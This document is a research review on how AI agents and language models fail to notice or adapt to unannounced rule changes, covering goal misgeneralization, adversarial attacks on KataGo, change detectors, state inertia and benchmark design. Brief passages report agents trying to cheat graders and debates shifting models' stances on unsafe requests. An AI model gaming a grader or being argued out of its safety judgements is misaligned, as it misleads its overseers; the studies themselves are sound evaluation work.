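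The main comparison covers 15 games with one variation each. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, and the others did worse. Non-expert human players practised each original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. They improved on 13 games, did slightly worse on one, and did clearly worse only on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout.

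The researchers chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so "10 of 15" is not an estimate of how often agents fail in general. On a wider set of about 30 variations of 17 games, every type of agent still did significantly worse than on the originals, though IMPALA's average stayed above the human benchmark. The comparison with people is uneven, because the players had 15 minutes to learn the variation while the agents could not learn at all. It shows that people adapt where a fixed policy doesn't, but not how quickly the players noticed the change.

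HackAtari includes both kinds of change. Recolouring objects alters only the situation, while stopping all the cars in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, alters how the environment behaves. Some agents in the study receive a set of objects with positions instead of raw pixels. Recolouring barely affected these agents, but most changes to the game's behaviour still hurt their performance. A better description of the scene seems to help much more with unfamiliar appearances than with new rules.

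### The encircled group in Go

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human and learned mostly by playing against itself. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The second program lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group and then slowly surrounds the ring. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) explains that KataGo treats such groups as nearly indestructible until it is too late to save them.

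The attacking program won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without look-ahead. It won 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough for superhuman play, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million. The attacker still loses to amateur human players. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an amateur player, learned the attacker's strategy by studying its games and repeatedly beat KataGo without a computer's help.

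Big ring-shaped groups had always been vulnerable, but KataGo's self-play apparently produced too few games in which that mattered. Its failure shows that an agent can be superhuman on average and still rely on a pattern with a large exception. It also shows that searching more positions is only a partial fix, because it helps less if the program misjudges the positions it finds. The failure doesn't test how an agent handles a rule change, since the rules and the goal stayed the same and no pattern stopped holding.

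Attempts at repair followed. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three:

- From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games from positions with the ring. The program learned to beat the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 65% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023 (at 4,096 positions per move). Another version won 56% against a network from May 2024 that searched 65,536.
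- The researchers ran nine rounds of an arms race in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers. A newly trained one, which used less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was to blame. The new program lost to ring attacks too.

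Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. A human player would find them about equally easy to handle, but the defence the networks learned against one did not carry over to the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent that shares its blind spots.

### Why a detector of odd inputs misses a familiar scene

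If the agent doesn't notice a change, a designer might add an alarm that goes off whenever the input looks unlike the training data. Later work reports that such alarms do no better than chance on the moved coin. In the original study, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help at any step, and a second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, then supplied the action. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods that asked equally often. The baseline asked with a fixed probability at every step.

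Five methods that asked for help when the agent was unsure which action to take all did better than never asking but worse than asking at random. The agent mostly asked at the far-right wall, after it had passed the coin. The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to place training inputs near a central point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. Using the agent's internal features as input, Deep SVDD did roughly as well as asking at random, and its requests were unrelated to when the coin came into view. Using the raw picture, it did only slightly better than the methods based on uncertainty.

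One reason is that a detector of this kind adds up departures across the whole input. Suppose an input has 1,000 independent features, each of which normally varies by one standard deviation, and the score is the sum of their squares. Ordinary inputs score about 1,000, give or take 45. If the misplaced coin shifts one feature by five standard deviations, it adds about 25 to the score, well within the normal range. Backgrounds and monsters also differ from level to level and take up far more of the picture than a coin. A monitor for that one feature would catch the change at once, but its builder would have to know in advance that the coin's position matters.

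The agent's internal features may not represent the coin. To see how well a helper could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on levels with moved coins. The one that used the picture asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that used the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and mostly asked near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent's network does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because asking near ledges worked well and the helper may not have needed any other cue. But if the conclusion is right, no detector that uses only those features can find the coin.

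Plaut describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues in which the helper, once asked, plays the rest of the level. The study defined chance as deciding at random, once at the start of each level, whether to ask. Deep SVDD and another established detector again failed to beat chance, but two simple rules succeeded. One was to ask when even the most probable action had a low probability. The other, which Trinh and colleagues had used as their baseline, was to ask with a fixed probability at every step. This second rule works like a timer when the handover is permanent, because the longer a level goes unsolved, the more likely it is that the agent has asked. Plaut notes that this works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun.

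The coin is also an easy case for input detectors because it is visible. If a key stops working but looks the same, they can't detect the change.

Some recent detectors for robots therefore also use other signals. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a run of odd observations with uncertainty about the next action. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) bases its warning on the robot policy's internal estimate of how far the task has advanced. Progress is a more relevant signal because it depends on what the robot's actions achieve. But the estimate can inherit the same mistake, as with the CoinRun critic, which gave its highest values near the end wall whether or not there was a coin.

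### How far varied training goes

In CoinRun, the failure was largely due to training that was too narrow. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the failure became much rarer. By the formula above, an agent that ignored the coin would lose at most 0.2 points per level on average, but that was enough for training to favor agents that went for the coin. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level could find a coin anywhere.

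Varying the training levels does not help if the feature that later changes stays fixed. The original agents trained on a huge range of levels, but the coin was in the same place in all of them. The amount of variation needed in that feature also differs from task to task. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

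Longer training episodes are sometimes enough to prevent this failure. In another of Shah and colleagues' environments, an agent was rewarded for collecting apples and could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In 200-step test episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, which were now useless, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they switched to apples.

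Adding variety late may work less well than including it from the start. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued it more and learned less about the new feature. This suggests that retraining can leave an old pattern in place, but it is only indirect evidence about adding variety late, because the second stage introduced a new target rather than a wider range of situations.

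Designers also cannot vary everything in training. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for its user to meet friends, and keeps booking them after the pandemic begins. To prevent this, its designers would have had to think of including a pandemic in its training. Plaut adds that the world keeps changing, so an agent may face situations that were impossible when it was trained.

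An agent that keeps learning after deployment has no fixed training cut-off, but it may learn too late. Shah and colleagues had an agent learn continuously in a world where it earned reward by cutting down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. As the agent got better at cutting, it stripped most of its environments bare, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to cut less. It never recovered in versions where trees could not grow back once they were all gone.

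Varied training can succeed and still may not produce an agent that notices change. The CoinRun agents trained with a few misplaced coins learned to go to the coin, which is a better pattern than running right because it still works when the coin is moved. If the coin then stopped giving reward and some other object gave it instead, that training would not have prepared them to notice. To learn to notice, agents need the rule itself to change during training, often enough that they get more reward by watching for changes than by not watching.

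## How language models weigh old and new evidence

Training may incidentally give language models some practice with changing rules. Patterns often change within the training text, such as when a table ends and a paragraph begins, or when a program assigns a new value to a variable. To predict such text well, a model has to stop continuing the old pattern at the right moment.

A model's parameters are fixed during a task, so it can adapt to a change only by using its context differently. If the task never changes, every step in the context is more evidence about the same rule. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that learn from their context, points out that after a change, the earlier actions and rewards may no longer justify the same choice. But the old steps remain in the context, and usually nothing marks them as out of date.

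### How a model continues a pattern

Most language models are transformers, which process text using *attention heads*. These components give each earlier token a weight and pass on information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Some are *induction heads*, which continue repeated sequences. If the context contains the tokens A B and later A again, an induction head gives a large weight to the B that followed the first A, which makes B more probable as the next output. The prediction can build up gradually across the model's layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-layer model that receives A B C A B. The token C may enter the model's top 20 candidates at the sixth layer and become the most probable only at the last.

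*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tests how much a model depends on these heads. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, ten examples and then had it sort short strings into patterned ones, such as XHXH, and unpatterned ones, such as ZEWF. Switching off one induction head made little difference. Switching off three or more cut the share of patterned letter strings the model recognised by about 76 percentage points. Some of that drop may reflect general damage, because the model also began to produce broken output as the researchers switched off more heads.

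A long run of one pattern gives a model more support for continuing it, partly because of how attention works. An attention head's weights add up to one, and each weight is proportional to e raised to a score for that token. If 100 old entries and one new entry all have the same score, the new one gets about 1% of the weight. To get half the weight, the new entry would need a score higher than the others by ln 100, or about 4.6. A long run is also often good evidence that the pattern will continue. After 50 lines in one format, the 51st is usually in that format too.

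The support doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the run. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) and *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) both describe it with a formula of this kind:

log odds of a pattern after N examples = b + γN^(1−α)

b is negative if the model initially gives the pattern less than even odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, discounts examples that largely repeat earlier ones. If α is 0.5, 100 examples count for ten times as much as one, and the hundredth adds only a twentieth of what the first did. The model starts to favour the pattern when the log odds reach zero. With γ at 1, that takes 16 examples if b is −4 and 64 if b is −8. The formula describes how a model picks up a pattern, but doesn't cover a pattern that changes partway through the examples.

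The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, included an early test of whether models could break a pattern on request. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the test, an entry by Tomasz Korbak. The prompt calls for six symbols alternating between A and B but "ending unexpectedly", and gives the first five, "A, B, A, B, A,". The right answer is another A. Every model did poorly. The smallest models in most series got some answers right, perhaps because they were worse at recognizing the alternation, but among the larger ones only two versions of GPT-4 and one of GPT-3 scored above zero.

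That result is now mostly of historical interest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that one worked example was enough to make accuracy rise again in the largest version of Google's PaLM. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 did better on the task when it reasoned for longer, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini showed no decline. The task is also easier in one respect than what an agent faces, because the prompt includes a warning that the pattern will break. Card-sorting tests are closer to an agent's situation because the rule changes without notice.

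### A transformer trained to expect a change

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, asked whether a transformer can detect an unannounced change at all. They used a problem for which they could calculate the best possible answer. The model receives a series of pairs, each made up of an input x (a list of numbers) and a label y. The label is a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus some random noise, and at an unknown point the weights change:

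y = w₁ · x + noise, up to pair n

y = w₂ · x + noise, after pair n

The model has to predict each label from its input and the pairs before it. If it knew n, it could estimate the new weights from the later pairs alone. Since it doesn't, the ideal method considers every possible change point k and averages the resulting predictions:

prediction = sum over k of αₖ × mₖ

The term mₖ is the best prediction if the change came at k, using only the pairs after k. The weight αₖ is the probability that the change came at k, given everything so far. If three candidate change points have probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and lead to predictions of 4, 9 and 10, the final prediction is their weighted average, 8.7. This method is closely related to Adams and MacKay's run-length method.

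Dudley and colleagues proved that a transformer can come as close as one likes to this average, and they did so by constructing one:

1. The first layer keeps running totals of a few products of the inputs and labels. These totals contain all the information needed to estimate the weights.
2. The second layer looks up the totals at each candidate change point and subtracts them from the latest totals. Subtracting the totals at pair 12 from those at pair 20, for instance, leaves the totals for pairs 13 to 20 alone.
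3. The next two layers use the result for each candidate to calculate its prediction and its probability, then combine the predictions into the weighted average.

The old evidence stays in the context, and the model subtracts its effect only to the extent that a change is probable. In this construction, the second layer needs an attention head for each candidate change point, so the model must be larger when the timing of the change is less certain.

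A proof that suitable parameters exist doesn't show that training will find them, so the researchers also trained transformers of the same type as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Each sequence had 30 pairs. In training, the change was equally likely to come after any pair from 10 to 20. In the test, it always came after pair 12, and the researchers averaged the errors over 5,000 sequences. Some models received the exact change point in advance, some received it only once the change had happened, some received only the range of possible change points, and some received no information about it.

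Right after the change, the models without advance warning still applied the old weights, and their errors rose to almost ten times the normal level. Those that were then told of the change recovered after one step, while the others needed several more pairs to work it out from the data. The model that received only the range closely tracked the ideal average, and the model with advance notice closely matched the best method for a known change point. A repeat of the experiment used sequences of 40 states, each dependent on the one before. In that version, a model with no information about the change point also closely tracked the ideal method.

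In the experiment, allowing for a possible change also made models less accurate before the change happened. The model with information about the timing was more accurate than all the others during that period, because it could rely fully on the old rule. At the 11th pair, for example, there is a 1 in 11 chance that the rule has just changed, and a model without the timing has no data on a new rule yet. New weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so its best prediction under a new rule is zero. The ideal prediction is therefore 10/11 of what the old rule gives. If the old rule gives 11, the model should answer 10, which is off by 1 whenever the rule still holds. Like the detour to check for a change in a maze, this adjustment is worthwhile only if changes are common enough.

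Forgetting the old rule isn't always right either. In one variation, the new weights were nearly the old ones with their signs reversed, so the old pairs could still help predict the new labels. The model with information about when the rule changed learned to use them, and again matched the best method for that problem.

Information about timing can also help a trained model. Dudley and colleagues gave a pretrained forecasting model data on infectious diseases in Thailand around changes in government policy. Including the distance in time to the policy change reduced the error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before it. The advantage faded once recent data showed the new trend.

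These results show that the architecture of language models lets them detect a change within one context, at least when their training included changes, but not that a general-purpose model does so. The theory covers only one change and linear rules. In the regression experiment, even the models given no information about the change could learn from training that it always came between pairs 10 and 20, as the researchers acknowledge, so none of them faced a change at a fully unexpected time. The models also only made predictions, whereas an agent's actions affect what evidence it gets.

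### Models trained on ordinary text

A model trained on ordinary text can adapt to an obvious change. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, a list of random numbers. The first 1,000 came from a bell curve with an average of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. Then the average jumped to 700. The average of the model's predictions quickly moved to the new value, but the predictions became more spread out than the numbers and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The researchers interpret the extra spread as uncertainty about what the numbers now represent.

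This change was easy to detect because a value of 700 is about 3,000 times as probable under the new curve as under the old one. An ideal detector would need only one or two new numbers. The result shows that even a small model can adapt after 1,000 old observations when the new ones are this different, but it provides little evidence about subtler changes.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model relies on its old evidence, using nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. It distinguishes the *content* of a belief, which is what the model predicts now, from its *weight*, which is the number of new observations the belief is worth. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 both put the chance of heads at 50%, but the next toss should move the first person's estimate much more.

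The researchers told the models about earlier tosses of a coin, added 16 new tosses and asked for an estimate of its bias. They varied the share of heads in both sets to see how strongly the estimate depended on each, then calculated

weight = 16 × (dependence on old tosses / dependence on new tosses)

An ideal observer gives 64 old tosses a weight of 64, which means its estimate depends four times as much on the old tosses as on the new ones. When the old tosses were presented as a list of heads and tails, the weight ranged from 20 to 53 across models. When only the total numbers of heads and tails were given, it ranged from 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

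The differences are large enough to matter. If the old evidence is worth 64 tosses, 16 new tosses should move the estimate about a fifth of the way towards the new rate. They move it only a tenth of the way if the old evidence is weighted as 151 tosses, and almost two thirds of the way if it is weighted as 9.

The ideal observer here assumes that the coin never changes. An agent that allows for change should give old tosses less weight, so a figure of 20 is not necessarily a mistake. But the possibility of change can't justify treating the same tosses differently depending on whether they arrive as a list or a total. In five of the six locally run models, the two forms led to clearly different responses to the same new tosses, even after matching for the initial estimate, though which form carried more weight varied. Long-running agents often compress their history into summaries, which could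 make them respond more or less strongly to new evidence even though their past observations are the same.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep an answer without the evidence behind it, so they have to work out from the text each time how much weight the answer deserves. The wording of the question also matters. When the researchers told a model only the coin's rate, no amount of new evidence changed its answer to one question, but under another question with the same correct answer, the rate counted as much as 54 tosses. When a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the context, 64 tosses counted as much as 58 to 67 under either wording. The models followed the written count even when it was wrong, so this works only if the agent counts correctly.

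Models can also misjudge how reliable a pattern is. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models up to 100 coin tosses, one per turn, and asked them to predict the next. Smaller models' predictions tended to stay too close to 50%, while larger models were often overconfident, with predictions too close to 0 or 100%. An overconfident agent might treat an action that works 75% of the time as certain to work, and could then mistake an ordinary failure for a rule change.

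### Long histories that resist an update

Language models sometimes follow a long history of old evidence even after an explicit correction. Liao (2025), in *Overcoming State Inertia*, calls this *state inertia*. In one test, a 16,000-token text gave a variable the same old value about 100 times, then assigned it a new value once, in the last 5% of the text. When asked for the final value, Phi-3.5, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, answered correctly in 27 of 100 trials.

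The latest assignment determines a variable's value, however often the text repeated an earlier one. That assignment was in the model's input, but the model answered with the value repeated most often. Favoring 100 entries over one would be reasonable if the entries were noisy measurements.

Liao's explanation is that a single update gets a smaller share of the attention weight as the history grows. Adding a penalty on attention to older turns, together with extra training, raised accuracy to 78%. This result fits the explanation, but the extra training could account for some or all of the gain.

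Another of Liao's tests had the model produce about 20,000 tokens in one style or under one rule and then told it to switch. The unmodified Phi-3.5 obeyed some of these instructions almost always and others rarely:

| Long history | Final instruction | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean English | Use modern slang | 100% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Give only the answer | 100% |
| Countries matched to their capitals | Match countries to currencies | 95% |
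| A code in which symbols stand for words | Use a changed code | 95% |
| Essays of 500 words | Answer in one word | 45% |
| Log entries in JSON, a strict data format | Write a table | 25% |
| Ordinary descriptive writing | Avoid the letter "e" | 5% |

A long history therefore makes a model persist with some kinds of patterns but not others. The changed mappings, which most resemble a rule change, caused little trouble, but the JSON format was hard to abandon. The result in the bottom row probably reflects limited ability more than the influence of the old pattern, since a small model would struggle to avoid the letter "e" even without any history.

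Results were similarly mixed for programming. Liao built 200 conversations of about 8,000 tokens in which the user had code written one way and then demanded another. Phi-3.5 stuck with the old way in 41.5% of cases on average. The rate was 12% when the user asked for a security fix and 76% when the user asked for a different style of programming, which would have meant restructuring most of the code. In all these tests the user announced the change, so the model had an easier task than an agent that has to infer a change from its results.

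Related problems appear in many models besides Phi-3.5, which is small and no longer recent. *Unable to Forget* (2025) replaced the value of an item many times and then asked models for the latest value. Wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same item. These tended to be recent values when there were few updates, and older ones as the number of updates grew. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models, and in every one, old information interfered with recall of new information more than new information interfered with recall of old. Studies of people who learn pairs of items usually find the opposite. More than 97% of the models' wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty, so a monitor that relies on an agent expressing doubt would miss nearly all of them.

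An agent's context also contains its own earlier actions, and the agent may copy them. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that models attended more and more to their own previous responses as a task went on, while their attention to incoming observations stayed about the same. Within those responses, much of the attention went to the token at the same position as the one being generated, as one would expect if the model were using its last answer as a template.

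Removing old context raised the models' average scores. Across eight environments, including mazes and web shopping, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. Its maze score rose from 39 to 74. Llama-3.1-8B gained about as much on average, but GPT-4o-mini gained only 1.4 points and did worse in two environments when it lost its full history.

These environments had no rule changes, so the study doesn't measure how long a model keeps following a rule that no longer holds. But it suggests how perseveration could reinforce itself. Each failed attempt adds evidence against the old rule, but also another example of the agent following it. A model that copies its own responses will tend to repeat the action, even though the example shows only what the agent did.

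### Beliefs that shift too easily

Accumulated context can also shift a model's stated position when nothing in the world has changed. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question before and after a task that filled their context. In some tasks, another model argued with them for up to ten rounds about moral dilemmas or whether to answer unsafe requests. In others, the questions were political, and the models read up to 80,000 words by political authors or did their own web research.

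GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate and in 72.7% after one-sided, information-based persuasion. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its position in about a quarter of cases under both conditions. Reading had less effect, and the largest shift was 27.2%, in Grok 4. After research, the six models changed their positions in only 1.7% to 10.8% of cases.

The results show that a model's position can depend heavily on what has recently filled its context. An agent might similarly abandon a reliable method after a long discussion of why it could fail, even though the method never failed. The results aren't false-alarm rates, however, because changing one's mind after a good argument isn't an error, and moral and political questions have no change point to judge an answer against.

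One tendency could explain both this result and the seemingly contradictory finding that long histories resist an update. The models may have responded more to the amount of text on each side than to what the text established. In Liao's variable test, 100 repetitions outweighed one correction, and in the debates, many rounds of argument outweighed a position the model had stated once. Nobody has tested this explanation directly across the two settings, and differences between the models could also account for the contrast.

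Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models' actions changed, using tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position. After a debate, GPT-5 changed its stated views in 54.7% of cases and its actions in 40.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated views in 24.9% and its actions in 40.0%. Under persuasion, both models' stated views shifted mostly in the early rounds, but their actions kept shifting as the conversation went on. Observing an agent's actions is therefore a better way to find out whether it still relies on a pattern than asking it.

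## How to build a test for an unannounced rule change

Experimenters usually give an agent time to get used to a rule, then change the rule without notice and record what the agent does next. An agent may succeed only because it never used the old rule, or fail only because the changed task is impossible, so most of the work of building a test is ruling out such explanations.

### Where these tests come from

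Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, presented the problem as a research challenge. In one example, an underwater vehicle that works reliably near the coast enters a region where unfamiliar kelp can foul its propellers and strong currents push it off course. It has to find out from limited experience when its surroundings changed and what to do differently. Langley proposed plotting an agent's performance over time and marking each change. On this *novelty response curve*, performance drops after a change and climbs again as the agent adapts.

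Langley drew on plans for SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2019 to 2023. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introduction to open-world AI* that researchers had often tested agents they had designed themselves, so the changes were not truly unexpected. SAIL-ON selected ten teams to build agents and six to evaluate them, and kept the two groups apart. Writing in The Conversation, Kejriwal, whose team built the altered Monopoly, compared this kind of evaluation to randomised controlled trials of drugs.

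*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes a Monopoly agent whose builders knew the broad classes of change, such as altered rents or rearranged properties, but not which ones their agent had faced. According to Holder and colleagues, such secrecy makes results hard for outside reviewers to verify.

Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, later distinguished weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning. They argue that a fully developed system should be "antifragile", meaning that it gets better at handling adverse events by going through them, as an immune system does. A test with a single change can't measure this kind of improvement.

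### Building the changed task

The first step is to check that the agent can do the unchanged task. Singh and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 eight times on each task and discarded any task it never solved. An agent that already scores zero can't score lower, so without this check a serious change could appear harmless.

The agent must also rely on the pattern that the test will break. Singh and colleagues had a model read the runs and list the agent's assumptions about what it would find, which tools and permissions it had, and how the system would respond. If nobody can read the agent's reasoning, a tester can apply the change to a copy that can't learn. If the copy's score doesn't fall, the agent probably never depended on the pattern. SAIL-ON ran a non-adaptive baseline agent alongside each adaptive one and found that some agents kept performing well simply because their approach didn't depend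 on the details that had changed. Without this check, a tester may mistake such an agent for one that adapts.

The next step is to break one assumption that the agent's strategy needs. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), a set of tests based on the video game Angry Birds, requires that no solution can avoid the change. In the paper's bowling example, every player has to deal with a lane that becomes slippery, because every ball must roll along it. When agents can avoid the change, their scores partly reflect whether they happened to run into it. Singh and colleagues checked for this afterwards by searching each agent's commands for the affected tools and files. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, 90.7% to 99.0% of runs touched the changed component, and at most 2.7% of successful runs bypassed it.

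Breaking several assumptions at once makes an agent's failure harder to explain. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) has agents work out a hidden rule that determines which of four actions is best in each case. It then changes the rule by replacing one relevant factor with another and reversing the effect of a second relevant factor, so it has to score the agent's recognition of each change separately.

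The change should also be realistic. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate the plausibility of their 345 changes, and 72% scored at least 4 out of 5. Wang and colleagues asked three people to rate 40 of their episodes. Human ratings are a useful check on a model's judgement because a model also helped to create the changes.

The goal and the scoring should stay the same when the rule changes. If the scoring changes too, the success rates before and after measure different things. Even with the same scoring, the new task may be harder or easier in itself. *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, by Pinto, Renz and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of change. "Hazard" changes lower the best achievable score, so even a perfect agent's score falls. "Bonus" changes raise the best achievable score, and "neutral" changes do neither.

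How well an agent scores without noticing the change also depends on how much changes. AdaExploreBench includes versions that start with the same cases, but after the change the best action is different in 25%, 50% or 75% of cases. An agent that had mastered the old rule and kept following it would still choose correctly in 75%, 50% or 25% of cases. A score of 70% would therefore be poor if the best action changed in 25% of cases, but good if it changed in 75%.

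The next step is to confirm that the old strategy fails and another one succeeds. Singh and colleagues kept a changed task only if the original reference solution failed, a revised one passed, and GPT-5.5 solved it at least once in eight new attempts. They also had a model read the successful runs to confirm that the agent had adapted, and they rejected the task if the agent tried to cheat the grader in any run. Without these checks, an impossible task can make every agent look as if it failed to adapt, or an agent can pass with the old strategy without noticing the change.

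Using one model to select the tasks can bias comparisons between that model and others. Singh and colleagues kept only changes that GPT-5.5 could overcome, which favours GPT-5.5 when it takes the test. But they also aimed the changes at GPT-5.5's strategies, which works against it, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. Selecting tasks with several models, or with one that won't take the test, would reduce the problem. Gamage and colleagues used human players to show that people could adapt to the changes in their test.

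Finally, the instructions shouldn't mention the change, and its timing should vary. If the rule always changed after the tenth task, an agent could learn to switch then without noticing the change. Gamage and colleagues change the rule after a random number of normal tasks, and Wang and colleagues change it after the fifth, sixth or seventh of 12 batches. Pinto and colleagues also reset the agent after each trial, so that it can't carry over what it learned about the test. Questions can also reveal the change. Wang and colleagues ask the agent which factors matter just before the change and again at the end, but they keep this exchange out of its later context.

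Singh and colleagues make the change before the run starts, so it breaks an expectation the model has from training, such as that a folder will be writable. A test of how quickly an agent drops a rule it learned during the task has to make the change partway through the run.

### Three controls

A control run has the same length and instructions as the test, but the rule never changes. It shows the agent's normal success rate and any false alarms, where the agent detects a change that didn't happen. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) counts false alarms in the original training environment for this reason.

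If every test run contains a rule change, an agent can score surprisingly well by guessing, even though the steps before the change can reveal false alarms. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of raising the alarm at each step, whatever it observes, and each run has 20 steps before the change and 20 after. It raises no alarm in the first half of 36% of runs, and in 64% of those it raises one in the second half, so 23% of all runs look like correct detections.

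The second control adds noise without a rule change. For example, a command might time out once and then work again. This control is needed because an unchanged run without failures can't show whether an agent overreacts to them. The temporary failure should look like the first sign of the real change, so that the agent has to retry or investigate to tell them apart. Varying the amount of noise is also useful, since Langley suggested that noisier perception might delay detection without affecting diagnosis or repair.

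In the *disclosed condition*, the tester tells the agent what has changed but not what to do about it. For the server task, "nohup no longer works on this machine" would be a disclosure, while "start the server without nohup" would give away the solution. If disclosure restores the agent's performance, the agent can handle the change and its difficulty was noticing it. If the agent still fails, it has trouble handling the change even when it knows about it.

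Gamage and colleagues have an "informed" setting that discloses less, where the agent learns when the change arrives but not what it is. A tester who ran both versions could separate noticing a change from diagnosing it. Neither version quite measures coping alone. For instance, an agent given full disclosure from the start can plan around the change and never has to abandon a strategy partway through.

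### Choosing the change and its timing

An abrupt change has a clear change point, which makes detection delay easy to measure. For a gradual change, the tester has to define one, such as the first step when a new strategy would do better than the old. Even with an abrupt change, the agent may not encounter it right away. If a lock changes at step 100 and the agent reaches the door at step 140, it could not have noticed before then. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* therefore measures delay from the first step when the change is observable.

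A late change gives the agent a longer record of success to overcome, so testing both early and late changes can show whether that record slows its response. But the run has to continue long enough after the change for the agent to detect it. By the earlier calculation, even a good detector needs 40 to 45 steps to notice a fall in an action's success rate from 60% to 40%, so it would usually miss the change if the run ended 20 steps after it. When feedback is noisy, it is best to base the pass mark on how long an ideal detector would take.

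A series of changes can show whether an agent improves with practice, as an antifragile one should. But the agent also learns to expect changes, so later results don't measure how it handles a surprise. Pinto and colleagues note that with several change points, it can be unclear whether an alarm is correct. With one change per run, a tester can line up the results by counting steps from the change, even though its timing differs between runs. Langley warns against stretching or shrinking the segments between changes to align them, because that hides how quickly the agent adapted.

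The tester also has to decide whether the change should break the old method. Gamage and colleagues acknowledge that if it does, detection becomes trivial in principle, because the agent only has to check whether its usual solution still works. They accept this because they mainly want to measure adaptation. To test detection by itself, they suggest separate trials in which the same solution works before and after the change.

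Warning the agent that rules may change affects what the test measures, though it doesn't necessarily spoil the test. A warned agent has reason to look for a change, so the test measures how well it finds one. Without a warning, the test also measures whether the agent looks for changes at all. Wang and colleagues don't tell agents whether a change will occur, while Pinto and colleagues assume that agents know there will be exactly one.

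Knowing that a change is coming can greatly affect how an agent should interpret a failure. Suppose the agent knows that one change will come in the next 40 steps, with every step equally likely. The hazard rate is 1 in 40 at first and reaches 1 in 10 after 30 steps without a change. At that higher rate, one failure in the earlier example of an action with 98 successes would put the probability of a change at 89%, compared with 6.5% at a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000. A vaguer warning, such as "conditions may change", has a smaller effect. The unchanged and noisy runs should include the same warning, so that the tester can count any extra false alarms it causes.

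### What to measure

The table gives one set of definitions. An "alarm" can be a report from the agent or, if the agent doesn't report changes, the point when it abandons its old method.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Detection delay | Steps from the first observable sign of the change to the alarm |
| Correct detection rate | Runs with an alarm after the change and none before it ÷ all runs with a change |
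| False-alarm rate | Alarms while the old rule still holds ÷ steps during which it holds |
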